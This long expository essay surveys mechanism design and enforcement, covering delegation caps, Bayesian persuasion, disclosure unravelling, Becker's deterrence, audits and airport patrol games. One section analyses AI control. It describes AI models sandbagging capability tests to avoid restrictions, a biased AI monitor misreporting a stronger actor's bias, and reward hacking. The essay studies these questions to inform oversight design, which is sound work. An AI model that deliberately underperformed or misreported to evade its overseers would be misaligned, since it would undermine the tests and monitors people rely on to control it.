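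A floor wouldn't help, because the agent never wants to go too low. A gap in the middle of the range wouldn't help either. An agent whose preferred action fell in the gap would move to the nearer edge, down about as often as up, which would make its choices less precise without reducing its bias. But if the agent has to work to learn the state, Ball and Gao (2024) find that a gap around the action it would choose without learning the state can be worthwhile, because the gap makes staying uninformed less attractive.

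Holmström observed that caps and floors need a "minimal amount of information and monitoring" (quoted in Galperti 2015, *Delegating Resource Allocation*). Galperti studies a society that writes spending rules for a government that always wants to spend too much overall but has no favourites among public services. He finds that a more biased government can need less detailed rules. For a strongly biased government, a single cap on total spending is best. For a mildly biased one, society sets the total cap high, so the cap doesn't limit spending when only one service is in great demand. Society therefore adds caps on individual services, even though it agrees with how the government divides the money.

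### Agents whose aims and abilities are both unknown

Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) apply these tools to AI agents in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*. The designer in their framework may not know what the agent wants, what it can do or what it knows. They describe an AI system as having preferences in the sense that its choices are consistent enough to predict, and they leave open whether anything inside the system corresponds to a preference.

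Suppose first that the designer knows only the odds of different biases. The designer would like to give a more biased agent a tighter cap, but that agent would claim to be less biased. Bergemann and colleagues prove that, as long as no possible bias is too large, one cap does as well as any menu of permitted sets. That cap is 1 minus the square root of the average squared bias. If the bias is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, the cap is about 0.78 and the average loss is 0.033. A designer who knew the bias each time would lose 0.031, so the missing knowledge matters very little. If the agent had complete freedom, the average loss would be 0.05.

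Bergemann and colleagues' most distinctive assumption is that an agent can hide an ability, for example by deliberately failing a hard problem it could solve, but can't fake an ability it lacks. They cite experiments on this kind of deliberate underperformance, which AI researchers call *sandbagging*, in which models scored lower after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions. They add that a system can sandbag without understanding its situation, because if developers retrain systems whenever they catch them misbehaving, only the misbehaviour they miss will remain.

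The assumption is reasonable for a well-guarded test. It fails if the agent can get the answers, because the agent can then pass without the ability the test was supposed to measure.

The revelation principle still holds under this assumption, but the designer has to prevent more kinds of cheating. Since the agent acts after it reports, it can lie about its type and then disobey the instructions for the type it claimed. The rules have to ensure that every such combination leaves the agent no better off than honesty and obedience would.

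In Bergemann and colleagues' model of testing, an agent's ability is the highest action it can take, and the designer sets a cap that depends on the agent's score. They point out that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have policies of this general form, which tie the release of a model to its evaluated capabilities. An agent can get any score up to its true ability, so if a lower score led to a looser cap, an able agent would score low on purpose. The cap therefore can't fall as the score rises.

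Whether this restriction hurts depends on how bias is related to ability. The table compares two agents, with abilities of 0.9 and 1, under two of the relationships that the paper plots. The ideal cap, the one a fully informed designer would choose here, is 1 minus the bias.

| | Bias at ability 0.9 | Ideal cap | Bias at ability 1 | Ideal cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bias falls with ability** | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
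| **Bias rises with ability** | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

When bias falls with ability, the designer can use the ideal caps. The abler agent has no reason to fail the test on purpose, since failing would lower its cap from 0.90 to 0.86. The less able agent would like the 0.90 cap but can't pass the test. The designer therefore does as well as if it had known everything from the start.

When bias rises with ability, the abler agent can gain under the ideal caps by deliberately failing the test, which raises its cap from 0.70 to 0.74. The designer wants to set lower caps for higher scores, but the best it can do is set the same cap for every score. Bergemann and colleagues prove that testing then has no advantage over a single common cap. If the ablest agents are biased enough to need restraining, that cap is 1 minus the square root of the average squared bias among the agents able to exceed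 it. If bias first rises with ability and then falls, the designer sets one cap for all agents in the middle and a looser one for the ablest, who can prove that they belong to the trustworthy group.

So the same test can be as good as complete knowledge or useless, depending on a relationship that the designer has to know beforehand. The model doesn't show which relationship holds for real AI systems. It also covers only caps. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that caps are not always the best permitted sets when ability varies, though in their simulations caps came close to the best.

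### A weak monitor for a strong actor

Bergemann and colleagues then let the human delegate supervision to a weaker AI system, the monitor. The stronger system, the actor, sees the state θ and has a bias b. The monitor can't see θ or do the actor's job, but it can tell what b is, perhaps by reading the actor's written reasoning. The monitor has its own bias, w, so it wants the action to be θ + w. The human has to decide how much power to give the monitor.

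Under *approval*, the monitor lets the actor do as it likes if (b − w)² is at most 1/12 + w², and otherwise imposes the default action of 1/2. Under *permitted sets*, the monitor chooses the range of actions open to the actor. It sets a cap of 1 + 2w − b if the actor wants to go higher than the monitor does, and a floor of 2w − b if the actor wants to go lower. If b and w differ by 1/2 or more, the monitor fixes the action at w + 1/2. Under *rewards*, the monitor can attach any reward to each action, and it gets exactly what it wants by giving the actor −2(b − w)a for taking action a.

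In the losses, d stands for b − w and s for the absolute value of d. The middle row applies when s is below 1/2.

| Monitor's power | Monitor's loss | Human's loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Approval** | the smaller of d² and 1/12 + w² | b² after approval, 1/12 after rejection |
| **Permitted sets** | s² − (4/3)s³ | s² − (4/3)s³ + 2wd(1 − 2s) + w² |
| **Rewards** | 0 | w² |

If s is 1/2 or more, permitted sets cost the monitor 1/12 and the human 1/12 + w².

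The monitor is never worse off with more power, but the human can be. Suppose w is 0.1. If the actor's bias is 0.3, the human loses 0.09 under approval, about 0.063 under permitted sets and 0.01 under rewards. If the actor has no bias, the human loses nothing under approval, about 0.003 under permitted sets and still 0.01 under rewards, because the monitor pushes a well-behaved actor towards the monitor's own aims. Approval is best for the human when the chance that the actor is biased is below about 9 per cent, permitted sets are best between 9 and 12 per cent, and rewards are best above that.

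The human can avoid this trade-off by limiting the reward schedules that the monitor may choose from. In the menu that Bergemann and colleagues construct, the monitor picks a schedule by stating a value m for the actor's bias. The actor then earns −2ma for taking action a, where a is between 0 and 1. This cancels a bias of m, so an actor with bias b behaves as if its bias were b − m. If the monitor tells the truth, the actor takes the human's preferred action.

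A monitor with w at 0.1 would rather understate the bias by 0.1, because the actor would then still lean in the direction the monitor prefers. To prevent this, each schedule also allows two extreme actions, A and 1 − A, and bans all other actions outside the normal range. The rewards are (A − 1)² − 2Am for A and (A − 1)² − 2(1 − A)m for 1 − A, so the actor chooses A only when its remaining bias makes it want to go above 1, and 1 − A only when it wants to go below 0. After a truthful statement, the probability of either is zero.

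Suppose A is 1.8, the actor's bias is 0.3 and the monitor states 0.2. In nine states out of ten the monitor gets exactly what it wants. In the rest, the actor jumps to 1.8, which the monitor likes almost as little as the human does. Its average loss is 0.056, compared with 0.01 for telling the truth. The human doesn't need to know w, only that its size is no more than some bound W. Honesty is the monitor's only best choice if

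A > 1 + W + √(W² + 2W)

With W at 0.1, any A above about 1.56 is enough.

This is the strongest result in the paper, since a human who sees neither the state nor either system's bias gets the ideal action every time. But the monitor must read the actor's bias exactly, because the penalty that deters a dishonest monitor from lying also causes large losses when an honest one makes a small error. If an honest monitor mistook 0.3 for 0.2, the actor would choose 1.8 just as often as if the monitor had lied. The human's average loss would then be 0.081, nearly as much as the 1/12 from ignoring the actor and fixing the action at 1/2.

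There is little direct evidence for these formulas. The closest evidence Bergemann and colleagues cite is an experiment by Kenton and colleagues (2026), in which a second model criticised the acting model's work before an AI judge assigned the training reward. This reduced reward hacking, where a system earns reward by exploiting flaws in how its work is scored. The experiment supports the general idea of using one system to shape another's rewards, but it doesn't test whether a biased monitor would report honestly when given a menu like this one.

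### What the designs take for granted

All of these results need binding rules. In the regulation example, once a firm picks the smaller contract, the regulator knows that its cost is 4. Both sides could then gain by raising the quantity from 4 to 6. A low-cost firm that expects the regulator to do this can claim high costs, sell 6 units for 24 and earn 12, more than the 8 it would earn by reporting its costs honestly. The contracts therefore work only if the regulator will refuse to raise the quantity, even when doing so would benefit both sides.

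Kolotilin and colleagues study a principal that can rule out certain decisions in advance but can't promise how it will choose among the rest. It does best to keep a limited number of decisions, each tilted towards what the agent wants, so that the principal won't be tempted to overrule the agent's advice. They suggest this is why many universities limit themselves to granting tenure or dismissing the candidate. A principal with this partial power does better than one that can't commit at all, but worse than one whose rules bind completely.

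The rule-setter also has to know the structure of the problem. The regulator doesn't know the firm's cost, but it knows the cost is either 2 or 4 and how likely each is. The designer of AI tests knows how bias varies with ability. Gabriel Carroll's work on contracts for agents with unknown actions relaxes part of this requirement. The designer also has to assume that the agents will settle on the equilibrium it had in mind. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences warns that honesty may be only one equilibrium among several, and describes auctions in which bidders share out the goods at very low prices. Having several agents creates this risk, but it also lets the designer check one agent's report against another's.

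Most of the models also describe a single encounter. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends the framework to AI agents whose current behaviour affects what the designer lets them do later. In Tian's simplest case, the distortion caused by an agent's initial private information fades over time, but the distortion caused by its unseen actions may persist.

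Finally, the rewards and bans have to take effect. Bergemann and colleagues treat rewards as free and represent a ban as a reward of minus infinity. That may fairly describe a software agent whose operator can withhold a password or switch off a tool. Tian separates what an agent can do from what the rules authorise it to do. For a firm or an army, a written cap doesn't remove the ability to exceed it.

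## Controlling what the stronger party knows and must prove

A police force with a fixed number of cars and a fixed scale of fines can't watch every road, but it can choose what to tell drivers about its patrols. Economists call this *information design*. A rule-setter can also assume the worst about any agent that doesn't prove otherwise. Neither method requires the rule-setter to know as much as the agent or to have more force.

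### Telling drivers where the patrols are

Suppose the police can cover 30 per cent of the roads on any day, and drivers know this. A driver speeds unless the chance of a patrol is at least 40 per cent. If the police keep the locations secret, every road has a 30 per cent chance of a patrol and everyone speeds. If they publish every location, drivers slow down on the 30 per cent of roads that have a patrol and speed on the rest.

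A vaguer announcement works much better. The police name 75 per cent of the roads as the day's enforcement zone and send every patrol there, without saying which roads in the zone will get one. Each road in the zone then has a 30/75, or 40 per cent, chance of a patrol, so drivers obey the limit throughout the zone. They speed on the other quarter, where they know there are no patrols. Compliance is 75 per cent, with the same patrols and fines.

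The general theory comes from Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*. A sender decides what information a receiver will get, and the receiver, who knows how the sender decided, draws the correct conclusions from it. The sender can't shift the receiver's beliefs on average. Weighted by how often each one arises, they must average back to the *prior*, the belief the receiver started with:

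0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 0% = 30%

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that some way of releasing information will produce a given set of beliefs if and only if those beliefs average back to the prior.

The sender can therefore find the best policy from a graph of compliance against the driver's belief that a road has a patrol. Compliance is 0 until the belief reaches 40 per cent, where it jumps to 1. The *concave envelope* is the lowest curve that never dips below this graph and never bends upwards. It rises in a straight line from 0 to the top of the jump, then stays flat. At any belief p below 40 per cent its height is p/0.4, so at the prior of 30 per cent it is 0.75, the most compliance that any announcement can achieve. The police should aim for beliefs of 0 and 40 per cent, the two ends of the sloping line.

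If a 25 per cent chance of being caught were enough to make drivers slow down, the police should not reveal where they are patrolling, because the existing 30 per cent chance would deter everyone. Lazear (2006) draws the same distinction for school exams in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*. Incentives need to be concentrated when the desired behaviour is hard. If students find learning hard, the school should announce exactly what the test will cover, since a small chance of being asked about a topic won't make them study it. More able students will study everything if the school doesn't tell them what the test will cover.

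The agent can use persuasion too. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example, a prosecutor chooses how to investigate defendants, 30 per cent of whom are guilty, and must report the results. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The investigation that produces the most convictions incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60 per cent of defendants, although she knows that 70 per cent are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

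### Random crackdowns

Real drivers don't all have the same threshold. *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) allows people to differ in ways the police can't see. In its opening example, 50 of 100 citizens never commit crimes, and the other 50 do unless they are certain to be caught. Half of the citizens have brown eyes and half have blue, and eye colour is unrelated to crime. The police can check 50 people. If they check at random, all 50 potential criminals offend. If they instead announce that they will check everyone with brown eyes and nobody with blue eyes, only the 25 potential criminals with blue eyes offend.

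The police almost never need more than two groups, however people's temptations vary, because a straight line between two points on the graph is enough to reach the envelope. They need only one group when each additional check always deters fewer people than the last, because it is then best to spread checks evenly. Crackdowns stop working if people can easily switch groups, and people can change roads more easily than eye colour.

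Eeckhout and colleagues tested the theory on police records covering 6.5 million vehicles in the Belgian province of Eastern Flanders from 2000 to 2003. The police announced a stretch of highway and a six-hour window, but hid the radar and usually ran it for about three hours in one direction. A driver therefore had roughly a 25 per cent chance of passing a working radar in an announced window, compared with 1 or 2 per cent otherwise. The police fixed the schedule at least a month ahead, so they weren't reacting to the weather or to a sudden rise in speeding.

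After adjusting for traffic, holidays and other conditions, Eeckhout and colleagues estimate that announcements reduced the speeding rate by 5 to 15.5 per cent on one major highway and 8 to 9.6 per cent on the other. On a short third road, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Since only 3 to 5 per cent of drivers were speeding enough to get a ticket, an announcement changed the behaviour of fewer than one driver in 200. Speeding didn't fall on other roads on the same days, which suggests drivers were responding to the announced risk and not just to a reminder that radars exist.

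The theory also predicts that police with more resources will run more crackdowns, but not more intense ones. In the patrol example, a force that could cover 32 per cent of the roads should widen the zone to 80 per cent and keep the chance of a patrol there at 40 per cent. In Flanders, the number of tickets the police could issue rose from 33,951 in 2000 to 78,136 in 2002. Announced windows increased from 66 to 337, while the chance of meeting a radar in one stayed near a quarter. This fits the theory, but the same pattern would appear if the police had kept their usual shifts and run more of them. Eeckhout and colleagues also could not directly check whether drivers' responses had the shape that makes crackdowns worthwhile.

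A legislature may have to decide what its police should know. If they can predict crime well, they may concentrate their searches on the most likely offenders, including people whom searches will never deter. *Predictive Policing* models this problem and finds that better prediction can increase crime. In the model, the best policy can be to give the police a version of the data that directs them towards people they can deter, rather than to ban the data.

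### Drivers who know more or believe less

The 75 per cent figure assumes that drivers learn about patrols only from the police. Suppose half of them have an app that shows every patrol. Those drivers slow down on 30 per cent of the roads while the others slow down on 75 per cent, so average compliance falls to 52.5 per cent. If everyone has the app, it falls to 30 per cent, the same as if the police had published every location. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender can still use their method when the receiver has other sources, by recalculating the graph to include what the receiver might learn, but the gain may be much smaller.

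Drivers must also believe the announcement. The police would like to name every road, but then the chance of meeting a patrol in the "zone" would be 30 per cent again and nobody would slow down. Even mild doubt matters, because the best announcement raises that chance only just enough to slow drivers down. If drivers think that one in ten promised patrols never turns up, they put the chance at 36 per cent and speed everywhere. Police who expect this doubt can shrink the zone to 67.5 per cent of the roads, which brings drivers' estimate back up to 40 per cent.

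The police may also be wrong about what drivers believed beforehand. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers a sender that doesn't know the prior and has only data on earlier messages. The sender treats every prior consistent with the data as possible and chooses the signal that does best in the worst case.

### Making silence count against the agent

A regulator usually lacks information about the firm it regulates. Tian distinguishes *monitoring*, which produces evidence about an agent, from *verification*, which limits what the agent can credibly claim. With verification, a regulator may be able to make the firm supply the missing information.

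The basic argument appeared in Grossman (1981), *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), *Good News and Bad News*. In Milgrom's version, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product. He can hide any of them but can't misreport them, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration or the law punishes false advertising.

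Suppose each firm emits 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 tonnes of a pollutant, with equal probability. Each firm knows its own figure and can prove it at no cost. The regulator charges each firm one unit of money for every tonne it believes the firm emits.

If every firm stayed silent, the regulator would charge them all the average, 3. Firms that emit 1 or 2 tonnes would rather prove it and pay less. The regulator then knows that the silent firms emit 3, 4 or 5 tonnes, and raises the charge for silence to 4. Now the firms that emit 3 tonnes come forward. The charge for silence rises to 4.5, so the firms that emit 4 tonnes come forward too. Only the firms that emit 5 tonnes stay silent, so the regulator knows exactly what they emit. Economists call this *unravelling*.

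By the end of this process, the buyer assumes that the salesman would withhold information only if it were very unfavourable. Milgrom calls this attitude "extreme skepticism". The salesman's best response to it is to disclose everything.

A regulator can gain a lot from verifiable evidence. In the earlier example of a regulator buying from a firm with secret costs, suppose a high-cost firm could prove its costs. The regulator could then treat any firm without such proof as low-cost, pay no rent and net 25 on average instead of 20.

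The regulator can benefit from the unravelling argument without working through it, by charging every firm for 5 tonnes unless the firm proves a lower figure. This rule helps an unsophisticated regulator that would otherwise take a selective report at face value. In a 1986 paper on relying on interested parties, Milgrom and John Roberts found that even a single interested party will reveal everything to a sophisticated decision-maker who knows which facts matter and what the party wants. Always assuming the worst can replace much of the sophistication, but the regulator still needs that knowledge. A regulator that has never heard of a pollutant won't notice that a firm has left it out of its report.

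### When firms can't or won't prove their case

Unravelling stops early if a firm might have no evidence to disclose. The accounting theorist Ronald Dye made this point in 1985 about company managers, who may stay silent because they have bad news or because they have no news. Suppose half the firms in the example have no meter, and the regulator can't tell which ones. Firms with meters that emit 1, 2 or 3 tonnes disclose their figures. Those that emit 4 or 5 tonnes stay silent and are charged for only about 3.4 tonnes, the average emissions of all silent firms.

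The regulator could still charge every silent firm for 5 tonnes, but firms without meters would then pay for an average of 2 tonnes more than they emit. Making every firm install a meter would usually be fairer, because the regulator would then know that a silent firm was withholding its reading.

The cost of proof can also stop the process. If a proof costs 1.2, firms that emit 1 or 2 tonnes still come forward as the charge for silence rises, because proving their emissions saves them more than 1.2. When the charge reaches 4, a firm that emits 3 tonnes would save only 1 by proving it, so it stays silent and the regulator can't distinguish it from dirtier firms. Charging silent firms for 5 tonnes would bring the 3-tonne firm forward, but a firm that emits 4 tonnes would still find the proof too expensive and overpay.

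Forgery is worse because it also undermines honest firms' evidence. A certificate showing 1 tonne saves the dirtiest firm 4. The regulator can rely on such a certificate only if forging one costs at least that much, including the expected penalty.

### The burden of proof for new medicines

US drug law requires this kind of scepticism. Under a 1938 law, a company's application to sell a new drug took effect after a waiting period unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Since 1962, the company has needed the agency's approval and has had to provide substantial evidence that the drug works, as well as evidence that it is safe. If the company submits nothing, it can't sell the drug. The agency may know far less about the drug than the company's chemists do, but it only needs to be able to judge the evidence.

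Unlike a meter reading, this evidence comes from trials that the company designs, so the company can act like the prosecutor. Suppose 30 per cent of candidate drugs work, the company wants approval whether or not its drug works, and it can design a trial with any error rates it likes. The table applies Kamenica and Gentzkow's method to three standards of proof. A correct decision means approving a drug that works or rejecting one that doesn't.

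| Confidence required for approval | Drugs approved | Approved drugs that work | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 60% | 50% | 70% |
| **90%** | 33% | 90% | 97% |
| **Certainty** | 30% | 100% | 100% |

Without trials, the agency would reject every drug and be right 70 per cent of the time. It does no better with a 50 per cent standard, because the company designs a trial that only just meets it. A higher standard forces the company to run a more informative trial. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that a receiver that can commit completely could force the sender to reveal everything by demanding certainty and otherwise taking the action the sender likes least.

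Real trials never provide certainty, so an agency that required it would keep every useful drug off the market. The agency must also be able to commit to any standard above 50 per cent. If its rule requires a 90 per cent chance that a drug works, and the chance turns out to be 80 per cent, the agency would rather approve the drug than reject it. A company that expected the agency to approve it anyway would run a weaker trial.

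Companies could also run several trials and submit only the successful ones. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that companies must submit the design of drug trials to the FDA in advance, and that major medical journals won't consider a randomised trial unless its organisers registered it publicly before enrolling anyone. Registration addresses Dye's problem because the agency knows a trial took place and can ask for the results. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that letting a sender hide results doesn't change the outcome, as long as the receiver knows which test the sender chose and can verify whatever the sender reports.

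Registration can't reveal the results of a study nobody ran. In another of Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples, a lobby can pay for research to influence a politician who wants the best policy. The lobby's ideal policy is a weighted average of the best policy and a fixed extreme one. If the weight on the best policy is more than half, the lobby pays for a study that reveals everything, and if it is less than half, the lobby pays for none, however extreme the fixed policy is. A rule-setter facing a lobby that won't pay for a study has to commission one itself, or refuse what the lobby wants until the lobby pays for one.

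## The view that detection and penalties are enough

A regulator that can't get a firm to prove anything can still send someone to look, and punish the firm for whatever the inspector finds. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treats lawbreaking as an ordinary economic choice. People commit an offence if they expect more from it than from anything else they could do with their time. Becker meant this to cover tax evasion and traffic violations as well as robbery and murder, and it applies to firms too. An agent that is *risk-neutral*, meaning that it cares only about its average payoff, complies if

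chance of detection × penalty ≥ gain from the offence

A rule-setter with few inspectors can therefore rely on large penalties. Suppose an agent would gain 100 by breaking a rule, and the rule-setter can take at most 400 from it, including any of the gain it recovers. A 25 per cent chance of detection is enough, because 400 × 1/4 = 100. If every inspection uncovers the offence, the rule-setter has to inspect a quarter of all cases. If the agent can conceal half of what inspections would otherwise find, the rule-setter has to inspect half of all cases. If the gain is 1,000, no amount of inspection is enough, because the agent would have a net gain of 600 even if inspectors caught it every time.

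### Replacing inspectors with fines

Becker looked for the cheapest policy overall, which is not usually the one with the fewest offences. He wrote society's loss as

L = D(O) + C(p, O) + bpfO

Here O is the number of offences, D the net harm they do, p the chance of conviction, f the punishment, and C the cost of catching and convicting offenders. The last term is the loss from the punishments. The factor b is about 0 for fines, because somebody else receives the money. It is above 1 for prison, because prisoners lose their freedom and the public pays the guards' wages.

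If offenders are risk-neutral, the number of offences depends only on p times f, so halving p and doubling f leaves the harm and the cost of punishment unchanged but reduces the cost of catching people. The authorities can repeat this step indefinitely, so the cheapest policy combines a tiny chance of conviction with an enormous punishment. If the rule-setter in the example could raise the penalty to 10,000, it would need to detect only one offence in a hundred.

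Becker gave reasons for not going that far. Judges and juries may refuse to convict if the punishment is very severe, so raising it can make convictions rarer or more expensive. People with judicial experience also tend to think that the likelihood of conviction deters more than the severity of the punishment. If they are right, Becker's theory implies that offenders like risk. They would rather face a 1 per cent chance of losing 10,000 than a 25 per cent chance of losing 400, although the average loss is 100 in both cases.

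Becker cites two early studies, by Smigel and Ehrlich, that used data from American states on seven kinds of felony. They usually found that offences responded more to the likelihood of conviction than to the punishment. Comparisons between states are weak evidence, because states differ in many other ways. But if the finding is right, a rule-setter that replaces inspectors with penalties loses some deterrence. The same change would increase deterrence for an agent that dislikes risk, as a cautious family firm might.

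### Announcing the odds

Becker treats the chance of conviction as something the authorities set. An inspector that decides each morning whether to inspect hasn't set that chance in advance. Von Stengel and Zamir solve an inspection game that shows how much this difference matters. The payoffs below, with the inspector's listed first, produce their results.

| | Agent complies | Agent cheats |
|---|---|---|
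| **Inspector stays away** | 0, 0 | −10, 10 |
| **Inspector inspects** | −1, 0 | −6, −90 |

Without commitment, the only equilibrium is random. As in the earlier game between a regulator and a polluting firm, the inspector's probability of inspecting, x, leaves the agent indifferent:

10(1 − x) − 90x = 0, so x = 1/10

The agent's probability of cheating, y, does the same for the inspector:

−10y = −(1 − y) − 6y, so y = 1/5

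The inspector's average payoff is −10 × 1/5 = −2.

If the inspector instead publicly commits to inspecting with probability 1/10, the agent complies every time. The inspector's only loss then comes from inspecting, and its payoff is −1/10. It inspects no more often than before, and the penalty is the same.

When the inspector announces exactly 10 per cent, the agent gets 0 whether it complies or cheats, but in equilibrium it must comply. Suppose it cheated. The inspector would get −9.6, so it would do better to announce 11 per cent. The agent would then lose 1 on average by cheating, so it would comply, and the inspector would get −0.11. But the inspector could always do better by announcing a figure above 10 per cent but closer to it, such as 10.5 or 10.1, so it would have no best announcement, which an equilibrium requires. The game is an instance of the general theorem that a leader never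 loses by committing to a randomised strategy.

Commitment also determines whether the inspector benefits from heavier penalties. Suppose an agent caught cheating loses 990 instead of 90. The inspection rate falls to one in a hundred with or without commitment. A committed inspector's payoff rises to −0.01, but an uncommitted inspector still gets −2 because the agent still cheats one time in five. Becker's argument for replacing inspections with heavier penalties therefore depends on the rule-setter being able to commit to its inspection rate.

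### Which reports to check

Many rule-setters ask for a report first and then decide whether to check it. Economists call this *costly state verification*, a term from Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets With Costly State Verification* (1979). In Townsend's model, only the owner of an uncertain income knows how large it turned out to be, unless someone pays to verify it. Townsend offered the model as an explanation of why lenders often use simple debt instead of contracts whose repayments vary with the borrower's income.

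Suppose a lender puts 78 into a business that will return 40, 100 or 160, with equal probability. Only the borrower sees the return, but the lender can check it at a cost of 6 and take everything from a borrower who has lied. The repayment must be the same for every report the lender doesn't check, because otherwise the borrower would choose the cheapest of those reports. The repayment can be smaller for a report the lender does check.

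A debt contract meets these conditions. The borrower owes 100, and the lender checks only if the borrower says it can't pay. The lender receives 100 in two cases out of three. In the third, it receives 40 and spends 6 on the check, which leaves 34, so its average is 78. Checking costs 2 on average. If the lender took a fixed share of the return instead, it would have to check reports of both 40 and 100, at an average cost of 4.

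The general lesson is to check reports that excuse the agent from something. Nobody has a reason to claim falsely to have earned 160.

Random checks can cost even less. Suppose people earn either 40 or 100, and a tax authority wants to collect 30 from high earners and nothing from low earners. If an audit catches a high earner who reported 40, the authority can take at most 90. If it audits a random third of the people who report 40, a liar loses 90 × 1/3 = 30 on average, the same as the tax. It doesn't need to audit anyone who reports 100.

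The authority can reduce the number of audits by rewarding people who turn out to have told the truth. Suppose it charges everyone who reports 40 a tax of 10, unless it audits them. If it audits them and finds that the report is true, it pays them 30. With an audit rate of one in four, the average payments are:

honest low earner: 3/4 × 10 − 1/4 × 30 = 0

high earner who lies: 3/4 × 10 + 1/4 × 90 = 30

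Low earners still pay nothing on average and high earners still can't gain by lying, but the authority now audits a quarter of low reports instead of a third. The scheme works because liars pay the tax of 10 when they escape an audit and never collect the reward.

Its drawback is that an honest low earner ends up with either 30 or 70, depending on luck. People who dislike risk would object to a large gamble like this. A small one is still worthwhile, because as the stakes shrink, the harm from the risk falls much faster than the saving on audits.

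These schemes also depend on the principal's commitment to audit. If they work, every report is true and the audits find nothing. *Mediated audits* (Pollrich, 2017) points out that a costly audit is then no longer in the principal's interest. It is also hard to check whether the principal audits at random as promised. A tax office that audits fewer people than it promised can say that the random draw selected fewer.

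### Patrols against an attacker who is watching

In security games, the same reasoning applies to attackers who can study a defender's routine before they act. Suppose airport police have one dog team to guard two terminals, one large and one small. An attack on an unguarded terminal is worth 6 to the attacker at the large one and 2 at the small one. An attack on a guarded terminal fails and is worth nothing. The police lose whatever the attacker gains.

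If the team always guards the large terminal, the attacker strikes the small one and gains 2. If the team splits its time equally, the attacker chooses the large terminal and expects to gain 3. The best plan is to choose at random, guarding the large terminal three-quarters of the time and the small one the rest. The attacker then expects 6 × 1/4 = 1.5 from the large terminal and 2 × 3/4 = 1.5 from the small one. Any other split would let the attacker expect more than 1.5 from one of the terminals.

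The police at Los Angeles International Airport have used software based on this idea, called ARMOR, to place road checkpoints since August 2007 and dog patrols since November 2007. Pita, Jain and colleagues (2009), in *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*, describe how it works. The police don't know what kind of attacker they face, so the model includes several types, such as a well-financed terrorist group and an amateur, and gives each a probability. The software looks for the patrol probabilities that maximise

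Σ over l of p_l × [ Σ over i of x_i × R_l(i, j_l) ]

Here x_i is the probability of patrol plan i, and p_l is the probability of attacker type l. After learning all the patrol probabilities, type l likes target j_l best. R_l is the payoff to the police when they use plan i and the attacker strikes j_l.

The largest of these games had 784 patrol plans and eight terminals. An older method merged all the attacker types into one. With four types, the merged attacker would have 8⁴ = 4,096 possible plans of attack. The newer algorithm keeps the types separate, and it solved games with four types within 80 seconds. The software then draws the schedule at random. Officers can override the schedule if they have specific intelligence, but the software warns them if a change would disturb the odds too much.

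In the model, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule protected the airport better than six teams assigned to terminals with equal probability. For one Friday, the police scored 1.37 with the three teams and −1.47 with the six. Weighting patrols towards important targets therefore makes them more effective, provided the estimated payoffs are right and attackers behave as the model predicts.

Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010), two of whom helped build ARMOR, also look at evidence from outside the model in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*. In laboratory experiments, volunteers chose where to attack pirates guarding their gold and were paid according to how well they did. ARMOR's schedules beat evenly random ones in every condition, whether the volunteers knew the defender's odds exactly or not at all. This is better evidence than the simulations because real people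 chose the targets, although volunteers may not behave like terrorists.

Taylor and colleagues also tested how much the schedules depend on the estimated payoffs. When they quadrupled the police's estimated loss from a successful attack, the schedules for one and three checkpoints didn't change, and the schedule for two changed only slightly. They warn that other changes to the payoffs could alter the schedule completely. They found that when several targets were equally attractive, it made little difference which one attackers chose.

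The evidence from the airport is much thinner. In January 2009, seven stops at checkpoints turned up firearms and led to five arrests. Nobody knows how many weapons got past the checkpoints, and Taylor and colleagues had no comparable figures from before ARMOR. Such finds are also hard to interpret, because a checkpoint that deterred everyone would find nothing. Senior police officers praised the system, and officers hadn't chosen to change its recommended schedules.

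Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had effectively measured deterrence, the cost of deploying the system, or the risk of attack with and without it. Even a clear fall in attacks would have been difficult to attribute to the software, because the police got a larger budget at about the same time as they introduced ARMOR. They had previously run one checkpoint a day in a fixed, repeating order, and the extra money let them run several.

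### What the rule-setter can take

A penalty deters only if the rule-setter can impose it. If a general's soldiers won't let anyone arrest him, the penalty in Becker's condition may be close to zero, and then even the certainty of being caught won't deter him from a small offence.

An agent without soldiers can still be too poor to pay a fine. In Becker's argument, the ideal fine takes everything an offender owns. *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1991) shows that when some people are richer than others, the best fine is generally below the wealth of the richest and may be below the wealth of most people.

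Suppose some firms can pay a fine of up to 400 and others only 150, and each would gain 100 from an offence. To deter the poorer firms, the rule-setter has to detect two offences in three. At that rate, a fine of 150 deters the richer firms too. Fining them 400 would also stop them from committing offences that do more good than harm, such as exceeding a discharge limit for a day to prevent an explosion.

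That last point depends on counting the offender's gain as a benefit to society, as Becker does. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, doubts that society places any value on what a murderer or arsonist gains. Counting the gain is easier to accept for breaches of technical regulations.

A rule-setter can sometimes take more by collecting a deposit in advance. If the agent with 1,000 to gain and 400 to lose also had to deposit 600, it would stand to lose 1,000, which would be just enough to deter it if it were certain to be caught. But an agent with no money can't pay a deposit, and a general can refuse to. Very large fines also affect people who have done nothing wrong. If a fine could bankrupt a firm, its lenders may lose their money, so they will charge higher interest to every firm they can't tell apart from an offender.

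### Fines that pay for concealment

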